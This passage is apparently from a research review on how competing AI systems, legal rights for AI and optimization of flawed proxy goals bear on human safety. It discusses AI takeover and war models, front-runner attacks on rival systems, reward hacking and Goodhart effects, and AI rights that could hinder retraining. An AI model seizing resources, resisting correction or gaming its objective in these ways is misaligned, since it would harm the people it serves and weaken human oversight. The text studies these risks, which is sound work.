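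This peace depends heavily on the payoffs. Let W be the payoff for attacking a side that doesn't fight back, and t the size of the transfer. The system obeys only if t > 1000, and humans prefer exploitation to leaving it alone only if W − t > 3000, so both conditions can hold only if W > 4000. If W is 3999, no right of this kind can prevent war. Even when the arrangement works, humans who grew kinder and left the system alone would give it a reason to attack them. The promise is also hard to believe, because every improvement for the system makes humans worse off, and humans who expected it to become stronger would have a reason to attack before that happened.

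### What contracts change

Trade can benefit both sides. Salib and Goldstein imagine an ordinary sale without enforceable contracts, in which each side gets a payoff of 3 if both perform, but a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5. Each side expects the other to cheat, so no sale takes place. If the victim can sue, the cheat ends up with 2, so both sides do better by keeping their word.

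Humans and AI systems couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But they could make small bargains, because courts would still exist to enforce these if either side broke them. For example, a system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked.

The system would need property rights to keep what it earned. It would also need the right to sue people who harmed it, since otherwise they could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms. Corporations, which also pursue goals of their own, already have these rights.

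In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, the podcaster Daniel Filan suggested that reputation might be the main reason trading partners keep their bargains, since people seldom go to court over a bad purchase. Salib replied that reputation works best in small communities where people deal with each other often. Between strangers, he said, it depends on background law, and at present the owner of an AI system could lawfully take everything in the system's account.

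War can happen only once, whereas trade can go on. At 3 per round, each side's total passes 5000 after 1,667 rounds. Let V be what each side expects to get from continued trade:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5000 | V, V |

If V is greater than 5000, each side does best to trade if the other trades, but still does best to attack if the other attacks. War therefore remains possible even though both sides would prefer peace. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

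How much trust this takes is easy to work out. Suppose that one side thinks the other will trade with probability q. Trading is worth qV to it and attacking is worth 5000q + 1000(1 − q), so it will trade only if

q > 1000 / (V − 4000).

When V is 5001, it must be 99.9 percent sure that the other side will not attack. The threshold falls to just over 50 percent when V is 6000 and just over 10 percent when V is 14,000. Trade worth barely more than a successful surprise attack is therefore far from enough. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains to be much larger. They also recommend granting the rights early, while humans could still exploit the systems safely, because giving up that advantage would show that humans intended to trade.

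They leave out impatience, and say that including it would generally only mean more rounds of trade before peace became the better choice. That is true only if the impatience is very slight. If each round is worth δ times the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds the 5000 from a successful surprise attack only when δ is above 0.9994. A side that valued each round a tenth of a percent less than the last would prefer the attack, however long trade could continue. A small chance in every round that trade will end for some other reason has the same effect. A known final round would also be dangerous, because each side would want to attack in it and, expecting that, in the round before.

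These thresholds come from illustrative figures, but the general point does not depend on them. Peace requires that the gains from continued trade be large compared with what a winner could seize, and that both sides expect those gains to last.

### When the stronger side stops needing the weaker

Salib and Goldstein cite research on people as evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The people in these studies had similar abilities and could go on being useful to each other, and it is uncertain whether either would be true of humans and AI systems.

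Salib and Goldstein think humans might stay useful even to AI systems that were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. They imagine an AI system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than any human, but computing power used for maintenance can't be used to find primes, so it might pay humans to do the work.

Whether an AI system gains more by hiring humans or by taking their resources depends on what it is short of. A system short of computer chips could gain by hiring humans, since they don't need chips to live. But humans do need energy, so a system short of energy would do better to take the power supply and let them "starve in the dark". Scenario studies separately examine how far humans might lose their economic importance before that point.

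Even without trade, the stronger side has some reason to compromise because war destroys resources. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 percent on average, so both should prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than that.

The same calculation works for unequal sides. If an AI system would win 95 percent of the time, it expects 76 percent of the original resources from war, and humans expect 4 percent. A peaceful split could leave humans with anything between 4 and 24 percent. If the system would win 99 percent of the time and war would destroy only 1 percent, humans could get at most about 2 percent. Peace remains possible as AI systems grow stronger, but the share that humans can defend shrinks towards zero.

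Salib and Goldstein accept that giving AI systems rights would not protect humans from a system that could easily win a war and had no use for human work. In that case, they write, "We are dead either way." They also admit that rights could make matters worse if a moderately powerful system used its earnings to become unbeatable. War would then come later, but humans would be less likely to win it.

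To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid systems from improving their own abilities without supervision and from buying weapons or political influence, and it could require them to disclose how they use their computing power. Salib and Goldstein would also deny systems the right to copy themselves freely and the right to keep their affairs private. Fines would have an effect they lack today, because the systems would own property that they could lose.

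Humans could also make conquest less attractive. One suggestion is a device that would cripple advanced chip production if machines took over, which might harm the machines more than it harmed us. It wouldn't need to work every time, since a fair chance of heavy losses might deter an attack.

These measures would help most while humans could still enforce them. They may preserve the balance of power for a good while, but they can't guarantee that it will last.

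### A peace that leaves humans out

In the model, all AI systems together count as one player. Salib and Goldstein defend this partly by arguing that millions of copies of one system, with the same goals, might act as a single decision-maker. But they concede that the incentives might fail if systems could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves. Hanson's hope, by contrast, requires many machines separate enough to want laws among themselves. If they merged into one agent, as some writers expect very capable systems to do, there would be no law between them to extend to us.

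One commenter on Carlsmith's essay about Hanson argues that AI systems wouldn't form a natural coalition against humans. Clever people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as one group, and their interests divide them in other ways. Conflicts among AI systems might similarly have humans and machines on both sides. Another commenter replies that this assumes many of the systems are well aligned. If they aren't, the outcome might look much the same to us even if the systems never unite.

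The reply has force because rival machines might keep a peace that excludes humans, as Yudkowsky expects. A legal order can be stable and fair to its members while giving outsiders almost no protection. Human law, for example, keeps the peace among humans reasonably well, but it gives AI systems no rights and permits factory farming on an enormous scale, even though many of the animals can suffer.

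People with property but little power have often lost it. Salib and Goldstein mention that Edward I expelled the Jews from England when his loans from them came due, and that the Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants with Jewish ancestry. But they point out that foreign companies and immigrants usually keep their property in countries where they can't vote. A government that taxed them into ruin would lose the benefits of dealing with them.

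So the weak can have secure rights without a share in government, but that security seems to depend on what the strong would lose by taking their property. Having many rival AI systems could help if some of them earned income from human customers or owned property jointly with humans, because an attack on our rights would then hurt them too. If human and machine property were easy to tell apart, the machines could protect their own and seize ours at little risk to themselves.

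### Whether power stays divided

*The polarity problem*, a draft by Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, asks whether there would be several powerful AI systems in the first place. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tentatively hope so. They imagine that each new system has a one in ten chance of being aligned with human values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10 percent chance that it is aligned. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and humans may have some influence as the junior partner in a coalition, as small states sometimes do. Their main worry is that humans could become "civilian casualties" of a long conflict between AI systems.

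A shared error would undermine this argument, because systems trained by the same flawed method might all turn out unfriendly. The argument also holds only if some systems have the right values, but multipolar value fragility concerns a world where none do.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then consider how a front-runner might eliminate its rivals. Suppose that the second system begins its development a time L after the first, and that both take equally long to become dangerous. The first then needs a time A to prepare an attack, and the second needs a time D to prepare a defence. The first system wins outright if

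A < L + D.

If an attack takes ten days to prepare and a defence takes four, a rival less than six days behind survives and one further behind doesn't. The time that both systems take to become dangerous doesn't change this, because it delays attacker and defender equally. Slower development therefore doesn't keep power divided unless it narrows the gap between rivals or helps defence more than attack.

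Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how someone might use the model with uncertain estimates. In their example, the lag is probably months while attack and defence each take days, and the chance of a single winner is at least 92 percent. They aren't forecasting these values, and someone who expected close rivals and quick defences would get a much lower figure.

The simplest version has only two systems. The first attacks as soon as it can, and the attack succeeds whenever the second has no defence ready. The draft later relaxes some of its assumptions, but it doesn't explore bargaining between the systems at length. Salib and Goldstein's model is useful here. A front-runner that could win might still hold back if it expected to gain more by trading with its rivals. Early in development, however, it might not know how much it would gain or how long it would stay ahead.

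A lasting balance wouldn't necessarily include humans. In this model, an attack is any action that permanently disempowers an actor with no defence. Two AI systems that had each prepared defences could remain at peace with each other while humans, who had prepared none, remained vulnerable to both.

### What checks can protect

The damage a flawed goal does depends partly on the situation. Suppose two societies use identical recommender systems with the same flawed goals. These are the programs that choose which posts and videos people see. In one society, people let the programs take up much of their attention. The other already manages such technology well, so its people give up less of their attention, keep more control over where their society is going, and suffer less damage from the same flaws.

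A simple approximation shows what a check has to do. Near the best possible state of the world, the value lost through a small change is roughly

½(λ₁δ₁² + λ₂δ₂² + … + λₙδₙ²),

where δᵢ is how far the world moves in one particular respect and λᵢ is how much people care about that respect. If checks keep δᵢ small wherever λᵢ is large, a machine with slightly wrong goals can do little harm. If they restrict only things that people hardly care about, the same machine can do a great deal. The approximation breaks down far from the best state, which is where an unchecked optimizer might take us.

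Laws against killing and theft protect some of the things people value most, are fairly easy to state, and could be accepted by many agents with different goals. It is much harder to write a law that requires the future to contain friendship or curiosity, or that forbids endless repetition of one pleasant experience. Rivals have little reason to enforce such a law against each other unless they happen to care about the same things.

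Checks can also give people time to correct mistakes. In her earlier post on fragility, Grace described the problem partly as a race between how fast people correct AI systems and how fast those systems gain influence. Courts, competitors and limits on self-improvement can slow the growth of that influence. But Salib and Goldstein's proposal could also make correction harder. A company can now retrain a faulty system at will, but if the system had the right to sue, the company might have to compensate it or persuade it to agree.

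Salib and Goldstein think people would quickly unite to withdraw AI systems' rights if the systems did something frightening. But the systems have less reason to trust rights that people can easily withdraw. Salib and Goldstein answer that humans would keep the bargain for the sake of the trade, which is convincing only while humans gain more from trading than from breaking the bargain.

Even if every check worked, the result might fall far short of a future that anyone would choose. If humans kept a secure thousandth of the universe, people with modest wants might be satisfied, but those who hoped for distant galaxies full of happy people would not.

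The owners of the human share would also probably rely on AI systems to advise them, teach their children and manage their affairs, so secure ownership alone wouldn't determine what happened within that share. Property law could stop other machines from stealing the land, but it wouldn't correct a trusted AI adviser that was slightly wrong about what was good for the owner.

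## Mathematical models of one optimizer with a flawed goal

An AI adviser that is slightly wrong about what is good for its owner may do little harm while it only recommends books, but a great deal once it runs the owner's whole estate. Mathematical models can separate the effect of the error from the effect of the AI's power by holding the error fixed while the power grows. The models below have a single optimizer, so they give a baseline for judging what competing systems would change.

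### A goal that leaves something out

The simplest flaw in a goal is leaving out something people value, like boredom in Yudkowsky's thought experiment. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the state of the world by L attributes, each of which a person values. The person's utility, U, rises with every attribute, and so does the state's cost, C. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C is at most zero. Each attribute also has a minimum.

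The person can change the world only through a robot, which stands for any AI system. Nobody can write down everything they value, so the person gives the robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

If this process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. Suppose the proxy omits quiet and some quiet remains. The robot could reduce quiet slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final. The robot therefore eliminates quiet even though its goal doesn't penalize it.

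Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers find revenue and engagement quality easier to measure than well-being, and use only those two as the proxy.

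For example, suppose no attribute can fall below zero, revenue and quality each start at 3, and the system always raises those two equally and lowers the other two equally.

| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first, because the system began with too little revenue and quality, and then falls. Most of the damage comes at the end. When the proxy reaches 90 percent of its maximum, utility is 18.9, still slightly above its starting value, and it falls by almost 5 points over the last 10 percent. Carlsmith had trouble thinking of a convincing case in which rivals could prevent most of the harm just by keeping an agent from going to an extreme, and this model is at least a formal example.

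The final state is still worth about 70 percent of the best possible one, so the loss is not catastrophic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under a further condition, optimization will eventually push utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every number u, the states with C ≤ 0 and U ≥ u form a closed and bounded set.) This condition holds, for instance, in worlds where each attribute, as it grows, adds less and less utility relative to its cost.

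In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth (2026) examines when maximizing a proxy is harmful and finds this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the omitted attributes may start too low to lose much. In one of Neth's examples, utility is the sum of happiness, x, and beauty, y. Neither can be negative, and a state is possible only if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A robot that maximizes happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If the world started with 3 of each, its utility falls from 6 to 4.25. But if it started with 2 of each, its utility rises from 4 to 4.25, so maximizing the incomplete goal is better than doing nothing.

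The theorem's condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. A proxy can obviously do harm even when there is a limit to how bad outcomes can get.

Neth suggests a simpler condition, that some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and every possible state in which it reaches its minimum is worse than the present. If this holds, optimization must leave us worse off than today, because it drives omitted attributes to their minimums. This explains the harm more cleanly, but anyone who accepts the condition has already granted that no amount of other goods could make up for losing that attribute, which is a mild form of Yudkowsky's claim about boredom.

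### Limited impact and repeated correction

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to prevent the harm. One is to forbid the robot from changing the omitted attributes. If the proxy is the person's utility with those attributes held at their present values, every gain in the proxy is then a gain in the person's utility. This makes the recommender safe, but it also leaves it unable to improve anything. It already uses all the available attention, so with diversity and well-being fixed it can only trade revenue against quality, and these are already balanced as well as possible.

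The other remedy is to let the person replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because the robot might destroy a vast amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone could react, so the only safe policy would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot reduces an omitted attribute only as much as it must to raise the proxy.

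The person can then choose the proxy by comparing the attributes' sensitivities. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility added by a small increase in it, divided by the resulting increase in cost. In the recommender the sensitivity of attribute i is 1/(2sᵢ), so scarce attributes are the most sensitive. The proxy should include revenue and quality at the start, when both are at 3. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the old proxy becomes harmful. The guarantee holds only near the state in which the person chose the proxy, so the robot must change the world slowly compared with how fast people respond.

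Combining the remedies gives a better result. The world approaches the best possible state if the robot may trade only between the most and least sensitive attributes, with everything else fixed, and people keep updating which attributes those are.

Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and people who could do that would hardly need a proxy. A less demanding rule is to stop the system when things start to get worse. But harm may take time to appear or may have some other cause, and the rule works only if the system lets people switch it off.

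*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a rule for when to stop optimizing a proxy if people can't observe true value but know a limit on how far the proxy might differ from it. The rule stops optimization before it would harm any possible true goal within that limit. Because the rule guards against harm to all of these goals, it may stop when more optimization would still serve the actual goal.

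*Correlated Proxies* (2024) provides another kind of guarantee, showing that the true gain over a system's original behaviour is at least the proxy reward minus a penalty term. A system that maximized this difference would avoid the harm, but in some cases the guaranteed gain can't rise above zero even when a better course of action exists.

### Goals that include everything

Neth also notes that a proxy may include every attribute and still be too simple. Someone who cares about x and y but doesn't know how to weigh them might tell a machine to maximize x + y when the true value is 2x + y. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems don't cover this case, because the proxy leaves out no attribute. The error is closer to the near miss Grace asked about, in which satisfaction gets a little too much weight relative to joy.

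Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, cover this case and several others. They imagine researchers who train an agent until its values pass some test of similarity to human values, and then let it optimize the world. Let f(x) be the value that humans put on a state x, g(x) the value that the agent puts on it, and p(x) the probability of that state before the agent acts. An optimizer with power k turns p into a new distribution, Ωₖ(g, p), under these conditions:

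- At k = 0 the distribution doesn't change.
- As k grows, the expected value of g never falls.
- As k grows without limit, the probability that g is close to its maximum approaches 1, and the expected value of g approaches that maximum.

One example is the Boltzmann optimizer. When there are finitely many states, it gives state x the probability

Ωₖ(g, p)(x) = p(x)·exp(k·g(x)) / Σᵧ p(y)·exp(k·g(y)).

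The sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. If the agent values one state 0.1 more than another, the formula multiplies that state's relative probability by exp(0.1k), which is about 2.7 when k is 10 and about 3,000 when k is 80. As power increases, the agent therefore goes from mildly favouring the states it values more to almost always picking the one it values most.

Cross and colleagues call an agent's values catastrophic if, for every starting distribution and optimizer, expected human value falls to its minimum as k grows without limit. They also define a partial version, in which expected human value ends up no higher than some level η. They ask which tests of similarity would exclude such values.

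In their finite framework, values run from 0 to 1 and the test allows the agent to be wrong about at most a fraction β of the states. If humans regard no state as perfect, so that f is always below 1, catastrophic values can pass if the test allows even one mistake. The proof uses an agent whose values match the human ones, except that it gives the worst state a value of 1. The agent therefore prefers that state to all others and, with enough power, will bring it about.

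Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two railway switches. Humans value letting both trains go straight at 0.9 and the two settings that divert one train at 0.7 and 0.4. Diverting both trains causes a crash, which humans value at 0. An agent that values the crash at 1 but agrees with humans about the rest is right about three of the four settings.

Humans are safer when they regard more states as perfect. If they regard m states as perfect, catastrophic values require at least m + 1 mistakes (provided that f takes at least three different values). Otherwise, the agent would share our top rating for some perfect state, and an optimizer could settle there. If 100 of 1,000 states are perfect, the agent would have to be wrong about at least 101 states. But this protection depends on 1 being the highest value an agent can give. If an agent could rate the crash above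 1, one mistake would again be enough.

The continuous framework describes the world with n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The test now checks that, for a randomly sampled state, the probability that f and g differ by more than a tolerance α is less than β. No matter how small α and β are or what humans value, some catastrophic g passes the test.

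The proof first lowers the highest human values slightly, which the tolerance allows, so that no good state gets the full score of 1. It then adds a thin spike that rises to 1 at the worst state. It also raises the lowest values slightly and adds a thin dip to 0 elsewhere, so that g still covers the whole scale. If the spike and the dip are thin enough, the chance of sampling either is below β. As k grows, the agent's probability concentrates at the worst state, where the spike peaks.

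Jenner and Treutlein's bound does not apply here, because it requires the error to be small in every state. Allowing larger errors in a tiny part of the world removes the guarantee entirely.

In the attributes framework, the agent cares about everything that humans care about and always wants more of it, but may trade one attribute against another at the wrong rate. Such an agent will end up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. The theorem is that the agent can have values that lead to an outcome worth η or less to humans if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less to them.

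One direction of the proof holds because an agent that wants more of everything ends up on the frontier, so if every frontier state is worth more than η, the agent's final state is too. For the other direction, no possible state has at least as much of every attribute as a given frontier state and more of some. One can therefore draw a surface that touches the set of possible states only at that frontier state, and construct values that rise with every attribute and reach their maximum there.

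Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant agent that values the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The frontier of possible trade-offs runs from a few excellent meals to a great many that satisfy nobody, and for each point on it, some set of values would lead the agent there.

The loss from using the wrong weights depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose the true value is 2x + y and the agent maximizes x + y. If the possible states satisfy x² + y² ≤ 1, the agent achieves about 95 percent of the best possible value. If it maximizes x + 2y, which reverses the weights, it still achieves 80 percent. On a straight frontier, where x and y can't be negative and x + y ≤ 1, reversing the weights moves the agent to the opposite corner, where it achieves only half of the best possible value. These figures support Grace's suspicion that modest errors of emphasis are survivable, at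 least where the frontier curves. The extreme outcomes in the theorem can require the agent to trade attributes at rates very different from ours.

### Whether training would find such goals

These theorems show that a catastrophic goal could pass the test, but not that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues say this themselves and describe the spiked function in their proof as not particularly natural. They expect most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

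Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible goal. Cross and colleagues suggest assuming that training favours simple goals, but the probabilities would then depend heavily on the language used to measure simplicity. On that assumption, a spike in a random place looks unlikely. A spike where every sensor falsely reports that all is well, as in Jenner and Treutlein's example, seems less unlikely, because a simple goal such as pleasing the people who check the sensors would produce it.

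In at least one model, catastrophe is likely, not merely possible. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes work by Marklund and colleagues in which an agent that selects among a very large number of outcomes does catastrophically badly with high probability. That result also depends on assumptions about how errors arise.

The theorems in Cross and colleagues' paper also describe what happens as k grows without limit. No real system has unlimited power, so they don't establish whether harm begins at a level of power that any system will reach.

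### One error at different levels of power

A small example, built like the finite proof, shows what happens along the way. Take 1,000 equally likely states. The agent is right about 999 of them, whose human values are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9. The remaining state is worth 0, but the agent values it at 1. The Boltzmann formula gives these results:

| Power k | Chance of the bad state | Value by the agent's measure | Human value | Human value if the goal were correct |
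|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 2.4% | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 40 | 66% | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| 80 | 99.5% | 1.00 | 0.004 | 0.89 |

Human value peaks at about 0.79, near k = 13. Up to that point, more power helps far more by avoiding poor states than it hurts by making the bad state more likely. The flaw reduces human value by only 0.02 at k = 10 but eliminates nearly all of it at k = 80, although the agent's values are equally accurate in both cases.

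The last doubling of power, from 40 to 80, raises human value only from 0.88 to 0.89 with a correct goal, but destroys almost all the value that was left with the flawed one. Someone unsure whether a goal is correct would therefore risk a large loss for a small gain by taking that step.

The agent's own measure rises throughout, so people who could observe only that measure would see steady improvement. Even people who could observe true value might not worry at k = 20, where the world is still much better than it was before the agent acted.

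Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimization, such as Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which chooses at random from a top fraction of the options. In this example, choosing at random from the agent's 45 highest-ranked states gives an expected human value of 0.86, better than the Boltzmann optimizer achieves at any k. The bad state is always in the group, but it has only a 1 in 45 chance of being chosen. Choosing from the top 10 gives 0.81, and taking the top state gives 0. Using a quantilizer doesn't require knowing where the error lies, but it does require choosing the group's size.

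### Why the turning point depends on the error

The bad state does so much damage because the agent ranks it above everything else. If the agent valued it at 0.95 instead of 1, the peak would move from about 13 to between 17 and 18. At 0.85, the error would be nearly as large, but the best ordinary states would rank above it. The chance of the bad state would then never exceed 0.7 percent, and human value would approach 0.9 as power grew. If the agent instead wrongly thought one good state was worthless, human value would barely fall, because many other states are nearly as good.

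*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every option's value is also harmless, since it doesn't change which option comes first. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much optimization a goal can withstand, because that depends on whether the errors affect the options that optimization favors.

Rarity helps less than one might hope. With N ordinary states and one bad state, the odds of ending in the bad one are, once k is fairly large, roughly

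0.9k·exp(0.1k) / N.

Power enters through an exponential, so it soon overwhelms a large N. A bad state that is one in a thousand reaches a probability of one half at k ≈ 35, one in a million at k ≈ 94, and one in a billion at k ≈ 158. Making the error a thousand times rarer delays the collapse by only about 60 units of k. It also makes the period before the collapse more reassuring. With a one-in-a-million error, human value peaks at about 0.87 near k = 46, almost as high as it would be with a correct goal.

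Aouad and colleagues find a similar logarithm in a model of learning from human preferences. A system chooses among responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It knows about them only through M comparisons, each of which reports which of two responses is better. The model measures optimization by K, the divergence between the trained system's behaviour and its original behaviour, and p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given request. The expected gain in true reward is then at most

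σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise this limit on the gain. If every response is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40 percent. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the allowed divergence should grow roughly as the logarithm of the amount of data. The limit does not by itself predict a collapse. In their model, responses that nobody has compared are average in expectation, whereas the agent in the 1,000-state example is mistaken about the worst state.

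The errors may also be random and spread across all the options. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) models the proxy as true value plus an error, V + X. If the error is independent of true value and light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, optimization can raise true value without limit, even with a penalty for departing from the original behaviour. For example, if V and X are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance, an option's expected true value is half its proxy score. An option that scores 20 therefore has an expected true value of 10, compared with 5 for an option that scores 10.

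When errors are heavy-tailed, very large ones are common enough to dominate the highest scores. A system can then achieve an arbitrarily high score while the true value stays about where it began, so the optimization is wasted but does not necessarily make things worse.

True value can therefore follow different paths as power grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. Khalaf and colleagues argue that, for a broad class of methods, true value changes direction at most once. They state this for any bounded true reward, which seems too strong. It holds when true value rises and then falls along the proxy's scale, as in the 1,000-state example. But if true value rose and fell several times along the scale,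 optimization could pass through more than one good region and more than one bad one.

### Why it matters how power is divided

In the example, the benefit rises with a system's power and then falls, so an arrangement that keeps every system near the peak can do far better than one that lets a single system go past it. If harm instead grew steadily with power, dividing power among many systems would only spread the harm among them.

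In a model world of eight equal regions, each with the same 1,000 possible states, every agent overrates the same bad state. One agent that optimizes every region with k = 80 achieves an expected human value of 0.004 per region, while eight agents that each optimize one region with k = 10 achieve 0.78. The eight agents' values are no better than the single agent's, and their errors don't cancel. They do better only because none of them searches hard enough to make the bad state likely.

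But dividing up the regions doesn't by itself reduce k. Eight agents with k = 80, each in sole control of its own region, would again achieve 0.004, as Carlsmith's picture of a universe divided among makers of office supplies implies. Power in this sense differs from wealth or territory, since an agent may have complete control of a small territory, or achieve little with enormous wealth if others can refuse or reverse what it does. Division helps to the extent that it lets agents resist one another in this way. Neth notes that a lack of control might keep a system from driving omitted features to their minimums, but thinks it unwise to rely on this always happening.

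The limit is also hard to set, because the turning point depends on rare errors that nobody has found yet, and there is no formula for converting a real system's abilities into a value of k. Competition might not keep systems below the limit either. If customers or investors judge rival systems by the proxy, they will prefer a system at k = 40, which scores 0.96, to one at k = 13, which scores about 0.83, even though the first is worth less than half as much to the people it serves.

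## Mathematical models of several competing optimizers

Customers who judge AI systems by a proxy may reward the wrong ones. A customer is in a much stronger position if she knows what she wants and can tell which system serves her best. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that, under certain conditions, such a customer can do almost as well with several AI systems that don't share her goals as with one that shares them perfectly.

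### A user with several biased advisers

The model has one user, Alice, who must choose an action a, such as which drug to prescribe. The value of each action depends on the state of the world, y, which she can't observe. She has some evidence about y, and the AI systems have other evidence. Alice's utility is u(a, y) and AI system i's utility is Uᵢ(a, y), all between 0 and 1. Each system's utility depends only on Alice's action and the state, so it gains nothing merely from being popular with her.

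The game runs in this order:

1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its AI system will reply to anything Alice might say. Deploying a model with fixed weights is a commitment of this kind.
2. Alice learns the rules and decides how she will question the systems and act on their answers.
3. Chance picks the state of the world, and everyone receives their evidence.
4. Alice talks to each system in private and then acts.

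The providers choose their rules knowing that Alice will respond in the way that is best for her. In an equilibrium, no provider could do better by changing its own rule while the others kept theirs.

Market alignment holds with error ε if some weighted average of the systems' utilities, plus a constant c, stays within ε of Alice's:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. The constant is harmless, since it doesn't affect which outcome anyone prefers.

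Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers come from drug companies. Suppose three companies each sell one drug. Each drug is right for a different third of patients, giving them a benefit of 0.7 and everyone else 0.5. Each company's system scores a prescription by the patient's benefit, plus 0.3 if the drug is the company's own or minus 0.15 if it is a rival's. Whichever drug the doctor prescribes, the three systems' biases sum to zero.

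| Prescription | Value to the drug's own company | Value to each rival | Average of the three | Value to the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drug | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wrong drug | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each system assigns a higher value to its own drug going to the wrong patient (0.8) than to a rival's drug going to the right one, so none of them is trustworthy as the only adviser. If company A had the only AI system, that system could recommend drug A to everybody. The doctor would have no reason to prefer either of the other drugs, and her average would be 0.57.

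With three companies, this can't last. When everyone gets drug A, company A's average utility is 0.87 and each rival's is 0.42. Honest advice would give every company 0.7, so either rival gains by offering it. The same is true of any other arrangement that serves the doctor worse than honest advice. Her utility is the average of the companies' utilities, so if hers is below 0.7, at least one company's is too, and that company would gain by advising her honestly.

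The general proof allows for an error ε. Let E be the outcome in some equilibrium, and let D be the outcome if one system switches to the rule that a perfectly aligned system would use. The proof assumes that D is the same whichever system switches. This holds whenever an aligned system could tell Alice exactly which action is best, because she would then take that action whoever told her. Write Ū for the weighted average of the systems' utilities. No system gains by switching, so Ū(D) ≤ Ū(E), and therefore

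u(D) − ε ≤ Ū(D) + c ≤ Ū(E) + c ≤ u(E) + ε.

Alice could always ignore the other systems and talk only to the one that switched, so u(D) is at least V*, which is what a perfectly aligned system would give her. Therefore, u(E) ≥ V* − 2ε.

The bound has almost the same form as Jenner and Treutlein's for a single machine, and it also requires a small error in every situation. Here, though, the middle step holds because no provider wants to change its rule.

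Collina and colleagues prove two other main results for cases where even an aligned system couldn't tell Alice exactly what to do. In one, she honestly reports in each round how good she expects each action to be, and at the end she is more likely to pick actions that look better to her. She gets close to the best possible utility if her evidence and the systems' evidence overlap, meaning that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. This guarantee is very weak for conversations of realistic length. With only two possible actions, the bound on her loss (apart from 2ε) falls below 0.1 only after about 10²⁸ rounds, although real conversations might do far better than this worst case.

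In the other result, Alice tests all the systems and then uses only the one that serves her best, as a company might sign with one provider after a trial. She gets at least V* − 2ε with no further assumption about the evidence. Once she uses a single system, the outcome depends only on its rule, not on which provider offers it.

Adding an adviser with terrible goals doesn't weaken these guarantees, because market alignment still holds if that adviser gets a weight of zero. In Carlsmith's divided universe, a newcomer with terrible goals does make the whole worse, because it takes territory, which Alice's advisers don't have.

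### What the guarantee requires

The AI systems in this model can affect the world only through Alice's choice. A system that could buy the pharmacy or change the prescription itself would not need to persuade her. Because Alice, unlike A, has all the power to act, the theorem doesn't refute multipolar value fragility. It does give a reason to keep decisions with people, since competition among badly aligned advisers can benefit people who make the final choice. A doctor who approved every recommendation without reading it would lose that benefit.

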